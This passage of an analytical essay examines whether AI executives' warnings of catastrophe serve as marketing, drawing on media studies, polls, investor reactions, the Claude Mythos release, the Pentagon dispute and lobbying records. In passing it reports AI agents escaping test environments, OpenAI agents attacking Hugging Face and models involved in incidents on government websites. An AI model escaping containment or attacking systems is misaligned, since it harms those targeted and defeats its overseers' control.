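Much of the evidence supports Alexander's argument that a corporate plot to spread fear would be foolish. Warnings give regulators a reason to act and customers a reason to hesitate, and plaintiffs can quote them in lawsuits. Zuckerberg recognized this in 2014. The plot would also need fierce competitors to cooperate, and a warning they all repeated would give none of them an advantage over the others.

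His opponents reply that danger implies power, the idea behind Serazio's joke about email. An investor might hear Amodei's fear of an internet takeover and conclude that Anthropic is about to own something extraordinarily valuable. It is also a weak defence to say that a company wouldn't do something so foolish, since companies often do foolish things. And executives who believe their own warnings could help sales without planning to.

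A warning can raise or lower the price an investor should pay for a company's shares. Suppose it persuades investors to raise their estimate of the company's value by 5 percent because its models seem more powerful. Suppose it also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of strict rules or a serious accident, either of which would cost the company 30 percent of its value. The expected loss is 6 percent, so the warning slightly lowers the share price. If the chance rose by only 10 points, the expected loss would be 3 percent and the share price would rise.

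Professional analysts seem to notice that safety may attract customers to an AI company, as it does to a carmaker, and that the danger of its products is a financial cost. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Morningstar tells investors that a failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and a loss of trust among business customers. It also calls safety central to Anthropic's brand and asks whether stronger safeguards could limit what the company earns from its best models.

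Warnings of catastrophe have not driven investors away from Anthropic. Its valuation rose from $170 billion to $965 billion in less than a year, while its chief executive was giving estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Mowshowitz puts the money it has raised at $141 billion. But its revenue was also multiplying, which would explain the rise even if fear of AI contributed nothing. When quarterly growth slowed to about 45 percent, prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as a company's valuation, marked Anthropic down by about 4 percent.

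A researcher could use those markets to test this directly by comparing Anthropic's implied value just before and just after Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, subtracting the movement of other technology companies, and doing the same for his earlier warnings. A consistent rise would support the claim that warning of danger helps sell shares, while a consistent fall would support Alexander. No such study appears to exist. Warnings also tend to coincide with other news, such as a new model or an accident, so the researcher would need many of them to separate their effect from that of the events that prompted them.

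## Press coverage, public opinion and the word "doomer"

Investors are a small part of the audience for warnings about AI. Most other people learn of the warnings from news reports and social media, and critics believe this attention is itself a reward. But the attention is worth little to a company unless it makes people trust the company or buy from it.

### How much of the news is about extinction

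In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared AI news from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used Google to find 5,846 articles on 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. A computer program labelled every sentence that mentioned AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as somebody giving a warning or being at risk.

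The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share that mentioned some danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. The later articles also mentioned AI more often, so each had more chances to mention a danger. But dangers also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all labelled situations, and explicit warnings tripled as a share of those situations.

These figures imply about 300 articles mentioning danger before the launch and 2,260 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, the growth in AI news alone would have raised the number to about 1,900. Most of the increase therefore came with the general interest in AI that followed a popular product, so a company that only wanted press coverage would have gained more by releasing a good chatbot than by warning people about danger.

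Many of the dangers had nothing to do with extinction. Two researchers read 400 of the sentences about danger and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase concerned fraud, abuse and cheating at school. Very broad or unspecified threats, which would probably include talk of extinction, roughly doubled to around 30 percent. The collection ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so it includes the pause letter but almost none of the coverage of the statement.

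Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted existential risk separately. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list and sort the harms in each article. The model identified harms in 16,312 articles, and one article could mention several harms.

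| Kind of harm | Share of articles reporting any harm |
|---|---|
| Society, including jobs and deception | 50.6% |
| Law and rights, including privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Effects on thinking and mental health | 14.2% |
| Harmful content | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environment | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, fewer than 3 percent of the whole collection. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own for 1,060 harms, about 15 percent of GPT-4o's were plainly wrong. The count also pools almost three years, so we can't tell from it whether extinction stories became more common after 2023.

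A small share of the news can still greatly benefit the few people who appear in it. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research that found ten AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space in the United States and Britain, and that the press favoured industry experts over academics. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, accuses lazy reporters of repeating whatever a chief executive says about doomsday. If that is right, an executive who warns of catastrophe gets more attention than a professor who voices the same fear.

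### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On the evening of 8 September 2026, the 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, puts them at 169 million views by 13 September. X can count the same person more than once, so probably far fewer people than that saw the posts.

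By paddo's calculation, that was 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received, which puts Leike's at about 6 million. Leike was much more senior than Coxon and had also accused his employer of neglecting safety. But Coxon wrote explicitly that AI could kill everyone, after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments. The attention a warning gets seems to depend heavily on recent events, so a speaker can't easily plan on it.

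Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He meant a plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board that week, also backed the warning. He said there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

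Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he had left the company before his shares vested. But he still held shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public, so he would profit if fear of AI raised the value of every lab. However, he had just told millions of people that OpenAI was irresponsible, which would have been a strange way to raise its value. He was more careful in the interview than in his posts, saying that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners.

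Hubinger's post was harder to explain, because he still worked for the company. Axios reports that people widely saw it as either "a nightmare communications gaffe" or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. The wording supports those who saw a blunder, since a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to announce that it has no plan for controlling its future product. Those who saw marketing could point out that Amodei did not disown the warning. paddo quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

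A simpler explanation is that Hubinger said what he thought. His estimate of more than 10 percent was ordinary in his field, where Hinton had given 10 to 20 percent for extinction and Musk had put the risk as high as 20 percent. Amodei, his chief executive, had publicly put the chance of a disastrous outcome as high as 25 percent, so he couldn't easily punish a researcher for giving a lower number. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan is also good evidence of sincerity, because it makes his own team look bad.

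### Claude Mythos

Anthropic faced a more direct accusation of selling fear in April 2026, when it announced a model called Claude Mythos. The company said Mythos was its most capable model so far but too good at finding unknown security flaws in software for a general release. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it only to selected companies, such as Microsoft and Apple.

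Lusthaus (2026), who studies cybercrime, describes opposite reactions. The BBC reported that finance ministers and central bankers feared for the security of the financial system, while sceptical experts questioned how capable the model was, and some dismissed the news as a "nothingburger". Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, cites an argument by Brian Phillips of The Ringer that the industry had previously called its products too dangerous to release. One example is GPT-2, a text generator that looks harmless today. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, recalls that Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought it too dangerous to release in 2019.

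The Straits Times' *AI's Doomsday Hype Highlights the Dark Art of Marketing* nevertheless calls Anthropic's evidence "unsettling", because Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. Outsiders can check whether the flaws exist, since the maker of an operating system has to confirm a flaw to repair it. It is much harder to check how much damage criminals would have done with Mythos, so the talk of disaster could be exaggerated even if the flaws are real. Most sceptics also had to judge the model without access to it.

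Mythos is the critics' best example because the ability that made it dangerous also made it worth buying. A bank that reads about a model capable of breaking into operating systems has a reason to want it before criminals get something similar. Hubinger's warning of a 10 percent chance of extinction gives customers no such reason, because it describes a failure to control AI, and no bank can buy protection from that. Anthropic did give up some sales by holding Mythos back. This would be evidence of sincerity unless the company expected the mystique to make up for the lost sales, or lacked the computing power to serve everyone anyway.

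### "Doom trolling"

Other critics see a strategy that goes beyond any one product. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, who works for the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives instead point to future dangers, which makes present ones look small. He notes that politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes in early 2023, but by September European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the one-sentence statement on extinction. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they secretly agreed on it.

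The order of events fits this account but doesn't prove it, because ChatGPT had just made AI far more prominent and scientists outside the companies were giving the same warnings. The press also still covered social problems. In Allaham and colleagues' collection, articles about harm mentioned them seven times as often as existential risk.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport calls this style of publicity "doom trolling". He compares it to Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that nothing can be done while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their own warnings, they should stop work and do everything possible to stop other labs. If they don't, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

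In Jacobin, Seymour also objects on technical grounds. Researchers may describe a language model as having goals because this predicts its behaviour well. Seymour thinks people who warn of extinction treat these goals as real forces that can generate new ones, such as a drive for self-preservation. If he is right, the warnings are mistaken, but a sincere person could easily make this mistake.

Newport's dilemma leaves out the executive who keeps building AI because they fear that less careful people would otherwise build it first. This reasoning may be wrong or self-serving, but an executive who believes it can warn about AI and keep building it without lying.

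The comparison with other industries is a bigger problem for the critics. Kayser-Bril himself says that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents, and one of Newport's readers replied that fossil fuel companies had concealed the harm they knew their products could do. Businesses with dangerous products have usually found it more profitable to keep quiet about the danger. Critics answer that AI is different because its danger proves its power, whereas a truck that catches fire is only defective. If the public understood the warnings that way, the warnings should make people more enthusiastic about AI or the companies that build it.

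### What the public believes

Three polls in 2026 asked Americans about extinction in different words. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents one by The Argument, a magazine. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports one that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico. The third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

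| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

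The wording probably explains much of the difference between the results, since people can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely. The 37 percent who called the risk "significant" or "almost certain" in September are the closest match to the 27 percent in June. Fear may have risen over the summer, but the two polls surveyed different groups and offered them different answers. Many of those who expect the worst also give it little priority. In June only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

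In Politico's poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 percent said the warnings were marketing. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) calls the doubters a "loud minority".

Many people believed the leaders were sincere, but most did not trust them. Quinnipiac found that 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent did not have much, and 24 percent had some or a lot. If both polls describe the same public, at least about 24 percent of adults think these leaders mean what they say and still don't trust them. That is reasonable, because anyone who believes that a company sincerely sees a serious chance of killing everyone, and watches it carry on, has a good reason to distrust it. However, Quinnipiac asked about the leaders as a group, so one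 company could still have gained on its competitors by seeming the most honest.

Executives' warnings also seem to persuade some audiences less than real incidents do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservatives and liberals in July and August. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second replaced the three names with an account of how OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked the company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

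Engagious reports that the new script was much more persuasive. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script and was looking for arguments that would win support for safety rules, so the comparison between the two rounds is rough. The results still suggest that a famous executive's word does little to persuade conservatives, who may suspect the executive's motives.

### Whether the warnings hurt the industry

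AI was already unpopular in the United States before Coxon resigned. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken in late February and early March, in which 26 percent viewed AI favourably and 46 percent negatively. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens at about the same time and found that 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42 percent a negative one. According to Gallup (2026), attitudes had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults.

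In late September, Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected more good than harm. These figures had changed little since its March poll, even though the escaped agents, Coxon's posts and the chief executives' call for a slowdown all came in between. In October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that 57 percent thought AI was bad for society and 42 percent thought it was good (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view. The last two questions differ from those in the spring polls, so they can't be used to measure a change.

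The Quinnipiac comparison suggests that the September warnings did little immediate damage to AI's reputation, perhaps because it was already poor. It also shows no evidence that fear made people keener on AI. Many Americans had more ordinary reasons to dislike AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 79 percent of voters worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and Political Wire reports that about two thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres.

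Executives contributed to the fear about jobs too. Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That warning may have harmed the industry more than his warnings about extinction, since people can picture losing a job much more easily. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* says the founders now seem baffled when people take them at their word.

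A bad reputation doesn't necessarily reduce sales, because someone can think AI is bad for society and still use it at work. Anthropic's revenue kept growing throughout 2026. The polls are evidence against the idea that warnings win public affection, but pollsters didn't ask the businesses that buy AI whether a warning had made them want more of it.

### How "doomer" became an insult

The word "doomer" is older than the argument about AI. In the 2000s, people on internet forums used it for those who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial civilization. Around 2018 it became the name of a meme about a gloomy young man who has given up on the future. The word still suggests despair, which makes it a poor description of AI safety researchers, many of whom work on the problem because they think people can solve it.

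By May 2023 the word "doomer" was familiar enough in AI for Dan Hendrycks to use it when he presented the statement on extinction. That year, supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, used it as an insult. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who shared their outlook, wrote in an essay that June that professional experts on AI risk were paid to be doomers. He also divided people who wanted AI regulation into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "bootleggers", after two groups that had gained from Prohibition.

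In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a supposed network of nonprofits that a few billionaires in the effective altruism movement had paid to spread fear. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced the funding of hundreds of groups. As evidence that the money had changed opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap, including how freely people can criticise official policy.

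Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. A later Quinnipiac poll gives him some support. Asked which concerned them more, 52 percent of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing so on their own.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a similar complaint in January 2026. He said well-respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative" and were scaring off investment that could make AI safer, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*. He also called other chief executives' intentions "deeply conflicted". The press had been less gloomy than he implied, at least until late 2024. Only 38 percent of the articles about AI in Allaham and colleagues' collection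 reported any harm.

Huang's complaint counts against the theory that fear sells AI. Nvidia makes the chips that most labs depend on, so it would profit from almost anything that increased spending on AI, and Huang, its chief executive, thinks talk of doom reduces that spending. He may be wrong about investors, or he may dislike the warnings mainly because they encourage regulation, but in either case he has a lot of money at stake and regards them as bad publicity.

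### Whether the label changed what people said

People clearly used the word, but it is much harder to show that it silenced anyone. The clearest sign of an effect comes from Amodei, who wrote his hopeful 2024 essay partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. In January 2026 he criticised "doomerism" in the same essay that renewed his warnings. Coxon told Axios that the word doom was "kind of silly", then pointed out that serious industry leaders had spoken publicly about possible extinction. Engagious's second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Ridicule seems to have affected how these people phrased their warnings, but it didn't stop them.

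People who stopped talking about AI catastrophe are harder to find, because there are no statements to quote. Altman talked less about extinction in 2024 and 2025, while "doomer" was spreading as an insult, but he had several other possible reasons to sound calmer.

A better test would track AI scientists' social media posts from 2022 onwards and identify the first time a prominent account called each of them a doomer. If they then mentioned catastrophe less often than similar scientists whom nobody had attacked, the label probably had an effect. Critics tend to attack people who have just posted something unusually alarming, and most people's next posts would be milder anyway, so the comparison group should be scientists who posted something equally alarming but weren't attacked.

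The word "doomer" probably lost some of its force in late 2026. An insult works best against a small group, and by September about two thirds of Americans, including 60 percent of Trump voters, saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Christiano joined OpenAI's board the same week he warned of losing control, so the warning evidently didn't disqualify him. Even Sacks had begun to speak of a "panic", which implies that many people were afraid.

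People who warn about AI catastrophe still face contempt, even though the word "doomer" has fallen out of use. Sharp accepts that they may be sincere and well-intentioned, but writes that "some people are just crazy" and that the public should regard the frontier AI community as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". Proof that every warning was honest wouldn't answer him, because he doubts the speakers' judgment. Individual speakers may also face harsher treatment than before, since Johnston describes online attacks on former lab employees from the same September.

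## Influence with governments and its limits

Commentators' contempt matters less to an AI company if governments listen to the company. Critics point out that executives who warn of catastrophe have been welcomed at hearings, summits and White House meetings. These invitations give executives access, a chance to make their case. Executives have influence only if an official decides something differently because of what they said. Favourable treatment, such as a contract or a lighter rule, is separate from both, because a government can reward a company without believing its warnings, or believe them and act in ways that hurt the company.

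Altman had access when he testified to the Senate in May 2023, but Congress never created the licensing agency he proposed. If it had, he would have had influence. OpenAI would have had favourable treatment if the agency had then licensed it and turned away smaller competitors.

### 2023: hearings, a summit and the first institutes

Eight days after that hearing, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in London. In July Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei still cites that testimony as an example of his support for regulation, which he says has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

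Several government decisions followed. In October President Biden signed an executive order that told AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced the first AI safety institutes, teams of government researchers who test new models.

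The warnings probably had some influence on these decisions. Sunak announced the summit two weeks after meeting the three executives, and it focused mainly on the subject they had raised. But scientists outside the companies were giving the same warnings, so nobody can say how much the executives contributed.

The companies that warned about catastrophe gained little that their competitors didn't. The institutes had no power to block a release, and Congress passed no licensing law that could have kept smaller firms out of the market. In July seven companies, including Meta, had promised Biden that they would test their models before release. None of Meta's leaders had signed the statement on extinction, but it made the same promises as the labs whose leaders had.

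### 2025: an administration that suspected a trick

Most of this influence ended when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and, three days later, signed another that effectively ended the testing requirements. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

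Vance resembled the suspicious official in Morris's model, who discounts a warning because a biased adviser would give it too. If the companies had warned of catastrophe to win favour in Washington, by 2025 the warnings were losing them favour there.

That year, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei opposed the ban, arguing that AI was advancing too fast for regulators to go that long without active oversight. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, but state attorneys general and several Republican governors had also opposed it, so the vote is weak evidence of his influence. Congress did not adopt the national transparency standard he wanted instead.

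Altman, who by then was saying little about extinction, had excellent access to the Trump administration. The day after the inauguration, he stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. That summer the Pentagon offered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The equal amounts are no evidence that the military was rewarding or punishing anyone for warnings.

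### The Pentagon dispute

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and declared it a supply-chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it for Pentagon work. OpenAI then announced a deal that effectively gave it Anthropic's place in classified work.

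Anthropic gained customers at the same time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Claude became the most popular iPhone app that Saturday and led on all phones in the United States by Monday, while one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 percent. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) attributes the change to anger over OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Anthropic said that daily signups had tripled since November. Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026) treats this as a sign that a company can benefit from seeming principled. But November was three months before the break with the Pentagon, so some of that growth must have had other causes.

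It is hard to tell whether the new customers made up for the lost contract. About 830,000 people paying $20 a month for a year would bring in $200 million, but most people who download a free app never pay. Other companies that sell to the military may also have avoided Claude to be safe, which would add to the loss.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully, partly because it relied on two separate legal powers. In August a California judge ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can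 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is some evidence that the company is sincere. Anthropic held to its limits on military use when it could have kept the contract by dropping them, and the Pentagon's defence in court depended on the idea that the company might act on its principles. The dispute doesn't show how warning about catastrophe affects a company, because it was about surveillance and weapons, not extinction.

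### The administration reconsiders

The Trump administration began to worry about AI safety in the spring of 2026, while it was still defending the supply-chain label in court. Platformer attributes the change to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws. Officials discussed a formal government review of powerful models before release, much like the Biden policy Trump had abolished. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the renamed safety institute early access to their models.

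Members of Congress reacted to the model too. The Republican Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Lori Trahan eventually agreed, motivated by the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a broad safety bill for the most capable models.

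These are the clearest cases of influence since 2023, but they came from a demonstration rather than a prediction. Amodei had warned officials about AI for three years without influencing this administration. Officials could test Mythos, and the National Security Agency was soon using it to look for flaws in Microsoft products. Anthropic's decision to speak openly about what the model could do also contributed.

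Anthropic did not receive favourable treatment in return. When it wanted to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. Some officials were trying to phase out Anthropic's models across the government while others were trying to get Mythos to more agencies.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei asked for Trump's new executive order on AI to go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

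Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave the administration the opposite advice in July. He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and urged officials to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*. He also said that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". Nvidia had recently won permission to resume selling some AI chips to China, and Amodei opposes such sales. Huang had better relations with the White House than Amodei, who warned about the danger, but Huang's optimism may not be the reason. He also praised Trump and his advisers lavishly, and Nvidia matters to the economy whatever he says about extinction.

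### Washington loses patience

The September warnings again brought access to government but few results. On September 29, four days after the appeals court ruled against his company, Amodei joined other executives at the White House. They signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, which recommended steps similar to his proposal that month for outside evaluators. But the administration had already rejected his main request. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't.

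By October officials and lawmakers in both parties were tired of the subject. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that even those who favour AI saw the industry's leaders as a political liability and wished they would just build their products safely. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Officials were also annoyed that Amodei had attended the September meeting without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. The Federal Trade Commission was preparing an investigation of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

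### Amodei's November plan and the charge of capture

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier labs based on five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test and audit them.
3. Evaluators must work inside the labs.
4. A speed limit must prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. This could mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
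5. The law must govern the pace of frontier AI as a whole.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei would let the government block training or releases, and that Anthropic had just delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. No new law had passed in the eleven weeks since his first essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the new proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

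David Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb its fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Stoller (2026) makes a similar accusation from the left in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*. He notes that the labs face fierce competition, including from cheaper Chinese models, and were asking to set their own rules just as Anthropic prepared to sell shares.

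If Sacks is right, Anthropic's lobbying record should show that it sought rules that burden its competitors more than itself, and protection from rules that would burden it. That record can be compared with OpenAI's.

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024): safety duties for very expensive models | Asked for looser terms, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it | The governor vetoed it |
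| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it | Had asked for relief from state laws | The Senate removed it |
| SB 53, California (2025): published safety plans and incident reports | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025): similar duties | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Supported the final one | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
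| Outside audits in state bills (2026) | Wants them in federal law | Tried to weaken or defeat them, according to Alex Bores | Undecided in several states |

Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, told followers that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He cited OpenAI's effort against mandatory audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, admitted that the company didn't have one yet.

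SB 1047 is a poor example of capture by the large companies, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. They would have welcomed a law that they expected to protect them from competition. The capture argument is stronger for Anthropic alone, which has supported several rules that its biggest competitors resisted. A company that already does most of what a law requires can gain an advantage over competitors that don't. If Anthropic already spent $8 million a year on safety reports and audits, a law requiring $10 million of such work would cost it only $2 million more, while a competitor starting from nothing would pay the full amount.

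Amodei has also opposed having one weak national standard and a shield against liability, both of which a company trying to capture its regulator would want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits.

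Anthropic's conduct has been less consistent than this. In October it circulated a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws, and one of its policy officials then backed away from parts of it. According to Quartz (2026), the company had said in June that state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as strict, so the draft may not have contradicted its policy. But an AI company that writes the bill can choose the details that suit it, which is Stoller's main complaint.

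Export controls may be the most clearly self-interested item on Amodei's list. He wants the United States to stop advanced chips from reaching China, which would handicap the Chinese labs that are undercutting Anthropic on price. That position would also follow from his stated fear of authoritarian governments with powerful AI. He has lost ground to Huang on this issue.

### Who would pay

An example can test Sacks's point about fixed costs. The RAISE Act's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with such a law costs every covered company $10 million a year. Suppose also that a waiting period like Amodei's delays a new model by 75 days, and that the model would have raised annual revenue by 5 percent.

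| Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Cost of a 75-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (exempt) | Nothing | Nothing |
| $500 million | 2% of revenue | 1% ($5 million) |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 1% ($51 million) |
| $68 billion | 0.015% | 1% ($700 million) |

The compliance cost is unfair in the way Sacks describes. As a share of revenue, it is about 136 times larger for a company that has just crossed the threshold than for one with $68 billion in revenue. If the smaller company's profit would otherwise be 10 percent of its revenue, the cost reduces that profit by a fifth.

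But the rule would not hurt the competitors Anthropic has most reason to fear. OpenAI and Google could easily afford $10 million a year, and new start-ups would pay nothing. The burden would fall on a growing lab that trains its own frontier models and has just become large enough for the law to cover it. Some start-ups might sell themselves to a bigger company rather than cross the threshold, which would help the largest companies. A rule like this would therefore mainly help a company worried about future competitors.

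The waiting period, by contrast, would cost the largest lab the most money and give exempt start-ups and foreign labs time to catch up. Anthropic's June proposal for fines based on global revenue would also cost large companies more. Sacks's charge fits reports and audits much better than it fits the speed limit, which is the most demanding part of Amodei's plan.

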